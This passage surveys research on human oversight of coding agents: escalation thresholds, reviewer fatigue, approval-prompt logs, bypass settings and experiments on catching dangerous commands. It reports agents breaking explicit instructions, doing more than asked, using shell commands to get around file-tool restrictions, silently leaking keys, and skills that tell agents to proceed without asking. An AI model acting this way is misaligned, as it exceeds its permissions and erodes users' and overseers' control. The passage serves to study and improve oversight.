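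Besanson requires the system to deny an action when nobody can answer in time. Otherwise, escalation would stop protecting people when reviewers are busiest. A designer can also add reviewers, escalate earlier or block the whole class of actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds a set capacity.

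*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) adds the queue to the cost comparison and reaches a different policy. Each new request delays all those behind it, so the system should escalate when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of that delay. The cost of delay grows with the backlog, so when the backlog is large, the system should let through some actions that it would escalate if the queue were short.

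Whether this is acceptable depends on the potential harm. A platform that screens millions of posts can reasonably let a few doubtful ones through at busy times. For an agent that tries to delete a production database, Besanson's refusal is the safer default, because shorter waits don't make up for the loss. Under Wang and Rachev's rule, the logged escalation rate falls when reviewers are busy, whereas under Besanson's it stays the same but some escalations end in a refusal that no person made.

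Wang and Rachev also show that if a safety standard requires people to review certain actions, and those actions arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, no policy can both meet the standard and keep the queue from growing without end. The problem is worse when the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because its work has changed, since the system then has reason to escalate more and each extra request lengthens the queue. They show that the system should still escalate more as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

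A queue can affect the quality of reviews too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people who check AI-written drafts and want to minimise the total cost of errors and delays. Such a reviewer checks a draft only if its probability of containing an error is greater than:

Cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss from an error)

When the queue is busy, the reviewer's time is more valuable, so the reviewer leaves more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common, and the chance of error above which the reviewer checks a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then approve a draft with a 20% chance of error without checking it, though the same draft would have been checked before. The model does not assume that reviewers are tired or careless. Applied to approval prompts, it suggests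 that the human detection rate may fall as the number of requests rises, even among people who use their time sensibly.

When several agents share one person, the order in which that person answers their questions also matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that lack a piece of information and can either search for it or ask the person. It proves that no priority score calculated from each agent's own task alone always picks the best question to answer next.

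In one example, task A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that its answer can be found in existing records. Task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance, and only a person can answer task C. If A and B are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because the records will probably answer A and leave the person free for C.

They also show that an agent with other work may be right to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. In one example, giving the agent one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% under the best policy. They conclude that developers should not judge an agent solely by how rarely it asks. Their model concerns missing information rather than dangerous actions, and its agent can continue with other work, unlike one that stops at an approval prompt.

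### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. The simulation uses 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan labelled by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Turan chose hard cases, including disguised commands and harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Two-thirds of the actions count as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

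Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model gives each ambiguous one a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard escalates every action that scores at or above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a set capacity. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the chance reaches 20% at the 65th request.

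Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions skip review, but it also wears the reviewer down sooner. Turan tried a range of thresholds for three capacities:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that run at that rate | Dangerous actions that run if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
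| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety is greatest at an escalation rate below 100%. As Turan notes, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. It comes from a simulation, not from observations of real people. If the reviewer instead caught 80% of dangerous actions at every escalation rate, escalating everything would be safest, because each dangerous action would have an 80% chance of being stopped if escalated and no chance if it ran unreviewed.

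Turan did not fit the curve to real reviewers, and a gentler decline or a chance to rest would move the optimum. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, so the estimated shares of dangerous actions that run are probably too low. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). What counts as a missed harm therefore depends partly on whose judgement the analyst uses.

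Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang and colleagues, whose simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline. In their experiments on image classification, dividing the work between a classifier and an expert was more accurate than giving all of it to either. They based the general shape of the performance curve on psychological research, but both studies used simulated reviewers, so the two are not independent evidence that real reviewers behave this way.

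Turan's optimum of 64% to 72% also depends on the unusual mix of actions. Suppose the same reviewer, with a capacity of 25 requests, oversees an agent that proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and spread evenly through the day. The table assumes that the filter catches more of the dangerous actions as it escalates more actions overall.

| Actions escalated | Filter's detection rate | Reviewer's average detection rate | Missed harms out of 10 |
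|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 70% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 40 (4%) | 85% | 94% | 2.0 |
| 60 (6%) | 90% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 200 (20%) | 99% | 38% | 6.3 |
| 1,000 (100%) | 100% | 24% | 7.6 |

The safest of these rates is now 4%. If the reviewer's capacity were 50 requests, a rate of 6% would be safer than 4%, with 1.2 missed harms instead of 1.5. The same assumption about fatigue can therefore support a rate of 64% in one setting and 4% in another.

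### Why no single rate fits every deployment

The costs and detection rates can be combined in one rule. Escalate an action when:

Probability of danger × human detection rate × cost of the harm > cost of asking + cost of delaying other requests

The appropriate escalation rate is the share of actions that meet this condition. Suppose a harm is 100 times as bad as the burden of asking one question. If the reviewer always catches the harm and has no queue, the agent should ask whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If the reviewer catches only half of such harms, asking is less useful and the threshold rises to 2%. If a busy queue then triples the total burden of each question, the threshold rises to 6%. An action with a 4% chance of being dangerous should therefore go to a reviewer who has time, but not to one with a long queue. If the harm is severe and the threshold has risen in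 this way, that is a reason to block the action or improve the review rather than let the action run.

Systems that perform almost equally well can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system's errors were probably easier to pick out in advance, which average accuracy does not measure.

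Within one deployment, the same number of escalations can also be more or less useful, depending on which actions are escalated. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that reviewers should concentrate on the work where their attention improves the result most. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. If a test can establish that a code change works, a person can review the deployment command instead. Moving 40 prompts from code edits to deployment commands could prevent harm without changing the escalation rate.

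Some fields do set target rates. Breast-screening programmes, for example, have targets for how many women to recall for further tests, but they look for one disease in a fairly stable population. A coding agent may fix a typo in one session and change a live payment system in the next.

A developer can still use these formulas to check whether any escalation rate would work for a particular deployment. Suppose its agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and its one reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour. To keep utilisation at or below 70%, the escalation rate must be no higher than 2.1%. Suppose also that 1% of actions are dangerous, the filter has to catch 95% of them, and at that setting it flags 3% of harmless actions. The filter will then escalate about 3.9% of all actions by the rate identity, or 39 requests an hour. That is nearly twice the 2.1% limit and more than the reviewer could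 answer even without a pause. The developer would need more reviewers, a filter with fewer false alarms, or a sandbox that further limits the harm the agents can do.

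## Logs from deployed agents: how often people are asked and how they answer

Developers' logs supply some of the quantities in these formulas. The most direct published figure for how often an agent asks comes from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports data from one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version. The agent stopped to ask before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users agreed in 97.1% of those cases. Users therefore refused about 0.5% of all tool calls, or roughly one in 220.

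In the same week, users started 13.4% of sessions with `trust-all-tools`, a setting that lets Kiro run tools without asking. If the 15.8% includes those sessions, and they had as many tool calls on average as the others, Kiro asked before about 18% of the calls in the other sessions. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how many users have turned prompts off. Logs from Claude Code show that the share of users who do so grows with experience.

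### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sources of data. The first was Claude Code. Because it is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see how long the agent worked and why it stopped. The second was Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The researchers could see thousands of these customers' agents, but only one tool call at a time. Privacy constraints prevented them from inspecting the data by hand, so Claude labeled it and Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could.

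Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

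Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, fewer approval prompts may not mean less oversight. Anthropic concludes that legally requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

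Other explanations also fit the data, and Anthropic raises some of them itself. At the time, Claude Code asked about each action by default, so new users started with prompts whether or not they preferred them. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic measured interruptions per turn, which could also explain part of the increase. Users who have turned off prompts may have longer turns, which leave more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns would have to be only about 1.8 times as long for the rate to rise from 5% to 9%.

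The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. The curve starts with all users and ends with only these heavy users. If heavy users relied more on automatic approval from the beginning, the curve would rise even if nobody changed their habits.

Both trends are averages over users with the same amount of experience, so some experienced users could be leaving Claude Code unattended while others interrupt it often. Total corrections may even have fallen, because a user who answers "No" to a prompt and adds a comment has redirected the agent without interrupting it. Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December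 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

jellyfishresearch measured supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the user was active. It classed supervision as low if that share was 30% or less. This was true of 9% of turns in the shortest nine-tenths, but of 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of the difference follows from the definition, because a turn in this dataset lasts until the user next does something. The user may have been watching the screen the whole time. Some agents were also doing very little: one ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

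### How often the agent asks a question

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as evidence that Claude's confidence is at least partly calibrated, but notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as plan mode may affect the result.

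*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an academic dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 public code repositories whose developers chose to publish their agents' logs. The data run to September 2026 and contain 2 million tool calls. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, so they interrupted more often than the agent asked, which is the reverse of Anthropic's finding.

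The two studies cover different users and months, and they may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues give a call to Claude Code's multiple-choice question tool as their example of a question. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping, a method that could also count a question written as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Calls to the question tool are rare in SWE-chat, making up 8,601 of 1,996,558 tool calls across all agents, or about one in 230.

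Users of these agents exercised most of their control after the agent had acted. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and an escalation rate would include none of these responses.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, the scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Yet Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns in both cases, so how often it asked didn't reflect the fourfold difference in vulnerabilities. The projects may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that more questions would have prevented the vulnerabilities.

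### Human involvement in customers' agents

Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls on the public API came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person in the loop in some way. A person can be in the loop by giving instructions as the agent works, without having to approve anything, so the 73% is not an escalation rate.

On the API, people were less involved in harder tasks. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of tool calls for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. In Claude Code, people were asked more questions on harder tasks.

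In the sample of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If people were involved in these calls as often as in others, about 2,200 of them would have had nobody involved. The true number could be much lower or higher, because this estimate relies on overall averages.

An irreversible action can be harmless, as most emails to customers presumably are. An agent can also do reversible harm, for example by overwriting a file that has a backup. Anthropic could not tell whether the actions it saw were real or simulated, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking ones were security tests.

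### How people answer approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In August, it reported 97%, almost the same as Kiro's rate. Refusals thus fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic did not give a sample size or period for either figure, so it is hard to say why. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or Anthropic may have changed how it counts.

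Anthropic argues that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users are approving by reflex, but careful users would also have a high rate if most prompts concern harmless actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A user who wants a bug fixed will normally want the agent to edit the file and run the tests. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse those and approve the other 99%.

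The table shows two imaginary reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless actions refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Missed harms | 0 | 10 |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but they might refuse actions for different reasons. The careful reviewer's 20 other refusals might have stopped the agent from taking a poor approach, while the inattentive reviewer might have refused 30 harmless actions because they were slow or annoying.

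An analyst who knows how many prompts are dangerous can use the approval rate to calculate the minimum number of dangerous prompts that users approved. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 3 prompts in 100. If 5 in 100 were dangerous, users approved at least 2 of those 5, even if every refusal was correct. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, users could have refused them all.

Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of its plans, so people don't approve everything it puts in front of them. Similarly, in the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, the tool call that ends an agent's planning stage makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupts. A plan sets out choices about how to do the work, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. People may therefore reject plans more often because they disagree with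 them more often, not because they read them more carefully.

To separate inattention from agreement, researchers need to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did in a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

### How people avoid the prompts

Many users reduce the number of prompts they see. The table gives Anthropic's figures from June 2026 and Giri and Raina's figure for Kiro. Bypass mode turns off Claude Code's permission prompts.

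| What users did | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% | Active users of Claude Code's command-line version |
| Used bypass mode, or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Claude Code users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions |
| Started with `trust-all-tools` | 13.4% | Interactive Kiro command-line sessions |

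The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which permits nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users who had written a rule, in which case about half did.

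Allow rules lower the approval rate because they remove prompts for routine commands that users would otherwise have approved. Sessions in bypass mode produce no prompts, so the approval rate leaves out the users who were least willing to review.

Instructions can also make an agent ask fewer questions. Agents can load skills, which are reusable instruction files for particular kinds of task. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) analysed 1.53 million skills from public repositories. About one in seventeen contained a directive that loosens oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. In a hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of these directives applied unconditionally.

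A skill cannot remove a prompt that the surrounding software enforces, but it can discourage the agent from asking on its own initiative or tell it to add a flag that suppresses a command's confirmation. Sanko and Tian used a trained classifier to estimate how many skills contain directives that loosen oversight in these ways. In a test, the classifier found 61% of the loosening directives, and 70% of those it flagged did loosen oversight. They counted files, not how often agents load them, so the effect on real sessions is unknown. Directives that tighten oversight were more common than those that loosen it, at 36.4% and 13.3% of the lines that matched their list of oversight phrases.

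Vendors have been removing prompts as well. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made assisted permissions generally available in October 2026. With this feature, a model approves clearly safe requests and passes the rest to the user. In November, Amazon added a similar reviewer to Kiro that can also block actions. Most of the approval rates above therefore describe products in which people still answered routine requests. Where a model handles those requests, more of the remaining prompts should deserve a refusal, so a 97% approval rate would be more worrying.

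### Why people approve without reading

Interviews can show what people meant by an approval recorded in a log. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

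Some interviewees described being overloaded. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one said. Others had stopped paying attention after seeing so many similar requests, or were in a hurry to deliver something. Several relied on a sandbox to limit any damage. One practitioner felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

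About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they behave as they say, a user could approve 97% of prompts and still catch many of the dangerous ones. But the user has to recognise from the prompt that an action is risky or unexpected, and people may overestimate how careful they are.

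The survey partly supports Anthropic's view that people replace approval with monitoring. About 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents while they work. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring, and 52% said they check the result at the end. Some respondents evidently do more than one of these, depending on the task.

People who carefully check an agent's code do not always check its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Code changes can look clean even if the agent read a private file or sent data over the network while making them.

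Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect tiredness or time pressure. This is a problem for any system that stops asking based on past answers. If a tired user approves ten similar commands and the system then stops asking about commands of that kind, the escalation rate falls even though the user never decided that they were safe.

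### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly on the code-hosting site GitHub. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

They found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval and so saw no prompt. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. A few reports belong to both groups. In one example, Codex asked the user to approve a dense one-line script and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that changes files in place. The user had only asked to replace a single word in one file, but accepting that offer would also have allowed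 later changes to other files without a prompt.

More prompts might have helped in the 80 cases, and better prompts in the 31. In many other reports, the filter failed before a person became involved. In 77 of these, the agent could use a shell command to get around restrictions on its built-in file tools.

These counts do not show how risky automatic approval is compared with manual approval. People are more likely to publish a report about a wiped drive than about a prompt they refused in time. Calculating a rate of harm would also require knowing how many sessions of each kind ended without damage.

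### What the logs leave out

Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, and nearly all the detailed ones concern coding, which is comparatively easy to supervise because people can run tests and undo changes. Anthropic expects the move from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking an agent's work requires as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic and Amazon also published their approval rates while presenting automatic reviewers, so they had a reason to emphasise careless approval.

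SWE-chat is independent of both companies but has its own biases. About 16% of its sessions come from the repository of Entire.io, the company whose tool records the logs. If a user abandons everything the agent produced, the session never reaches the dataset, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing.

Above all, these logs do not record which actions the agent should have escalated. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, came closer by looking for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. They used a model to search 20,574 real sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 such episodes. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 10%, the agent did more than the developer had asked. In some of these, it might have been better for the agent to ask first.

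According to Tang and colleagues, 90.5% of the episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, but did not cause irreversible damage. That figure is uncertain, since the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found a loss that could not be fully recovered in 40% of the public reports whose outcome they could determine. Everyday complaints and published accidents are very different samples, and neither can be used to calculate the share of all actions that cause harm.

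Tang and colleagues could find a problem only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation, so they missed mistakes that developers quietly fixed or never saw. Zhong and colleagues found reports in which the affected user remained unaware of the harm, typically because an agent had silently leaked a password or key. Security researchers had discovered these cases. In an ordinary log, such a leak would look like any other command that ran successfully.

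## Experiments: whether people catch a dangerous action when asked

An experimenter can show people an action already known to be dangerous and record their answer, which is not possible with an ordinary log. Anthropic did this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

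The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Each tester made only one decision that counted, so the 95% confidence interval for the human detection rate is fairly narrow, roughly 12% to 16%. The reviewer's figure may be less certain, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same command, a single weakness in the reviewer could account for many of its 116 misses.

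Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers were therefore a poor backup. Having them check everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

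The table also suggests that it matters what a reviewer does with an action it considers dangerous. Claude Code's reviewer blocks the action, while GitHub Copilot's passes it to the user. If Anthropic's reviewer had passed the 937 actions it caught to people who answered as these testers did, those people would have refused 137 of them, and the overall detection rate would have fallen from 89% to 13%. People might pay more attention to a prompt that appears only when a model has flagged an action, but the experiment did not test such prompts.

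### Fatigue explains only part of the result

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline supports the assumption in Turan's simulation that people detect less as requests accumulate. But Turan's simulated reviewer started at 100% and never fell below 20%, while the real testers started below 20%. In this setting, sending people fewer prompts might at best have kept their refusal rate near 17%, and they would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands.

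Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized that command's position. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of their prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, a 5% detection rate late in a session would be barely better than refusing at random.

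A detection rate of 13.6% would be hard to notice in the 97% approval rate from Claude Code's logs. If 10 in every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, users like these testers would approve 8 or 9 of them. Catching all 10 would lower the overall approval rate only to about 96%.

### Would people do better in their own work?

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, which may have made them careless. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than an ambiguous one. The testers' experience is also uncertain, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

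Surveys give conflicting evidence on whether higher stakes would have helped. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, most practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write or delete something. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, found that for six of seven types of action, those in safety-critical work reported approving without close review more often than others did. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. These self-reports do not show that the same developers would approve a clearly dangerous command, but they make it risky to assume that people become careful when the stakes are real.

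The design probably favoured the reviewer in one respect, because a user is unlikely to have asked for a command that experimenters inserted. Anthropic had found that most of its reviewer's misses came from wrongly inferring the user's consent. The reviewer's 89% therefore may not apply to ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reviewer on requests of that kind.

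Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Willison agreed that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. The exact figure of 13.6% needs independent replication, but even if people caught three times as many clearly dangerous commands in ordinary work, they would still approve most of the ones they were shown.

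### People who check and still miss the problem

People also let bad work through for reasons other than inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

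Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The study separates three meanings of oversight. *Perceived* oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. *Behavioural* oversight is what they visibly did, such as running an extra test. *Effective* oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The table shows how far participants got on the 71 tasks.

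| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check of this kind. In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced revealing evidence of this sort but misread it.

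An activity log would therefore show extra checking in 92% of these tasks, but participants fixed the defect in fewer than half that many. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they fixed the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they did not.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Across all orders, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If the brief effect is real, people would have little reason to stay alert for a dangerous action after an agent's long run of harmless ones.

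The 39% is not directly comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Participants here were responsible for delivering correct code and had several minutes to check it. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, a far higher share than a developer would expect among approval prompts. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants fixed one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time, so a different set of defects could have produced a quite different average.

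### Showing people what an action would do

A clearer display of an agent's work can raise people's confidence without improving their judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of steps taken by a web-browsing agent to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with the new version but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old version. Participants who accepted wrong answers in these studies often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

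Warnings have also had limited success. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people. Among those who saw a static notice, 8.6% spotted a compromised agent, compared with 25% of those interrupted by alerts. The alerts helped most where the agent's work was easy to check.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tested approval screens for actions that look harmless alone but break the user's instructions because of something the agent did earlier. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the approval prompt gives no sign of a problem.

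Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person answered 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence into one statement: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent would now send it to the auditor.

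| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of also stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, participants approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the fourth screen than with the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

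The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which is a bigger drawback when danger is rare. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, the fourth screen would stop about three more dangerous actions than the short description. People would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and, taking the median times as typical, spend almost five more hours deciding.

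But the rates would probably change. The participants were unpaid volunteers asked to act as reviewers, and every second request they saw was unsafe. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the detection rate of Anthropic's testers. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, as older laboratory research on rare targets would also suggest.

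### Rules that people write in advance

Another approach is to let people decide what the agent may do before it starts, when they are not in the middle of a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional background in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

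One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had chosen to escalate, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about every action | Asked when a model escalated | Asked according to their own rules |
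|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average share of actions escalated | 100% | 56% | 61% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
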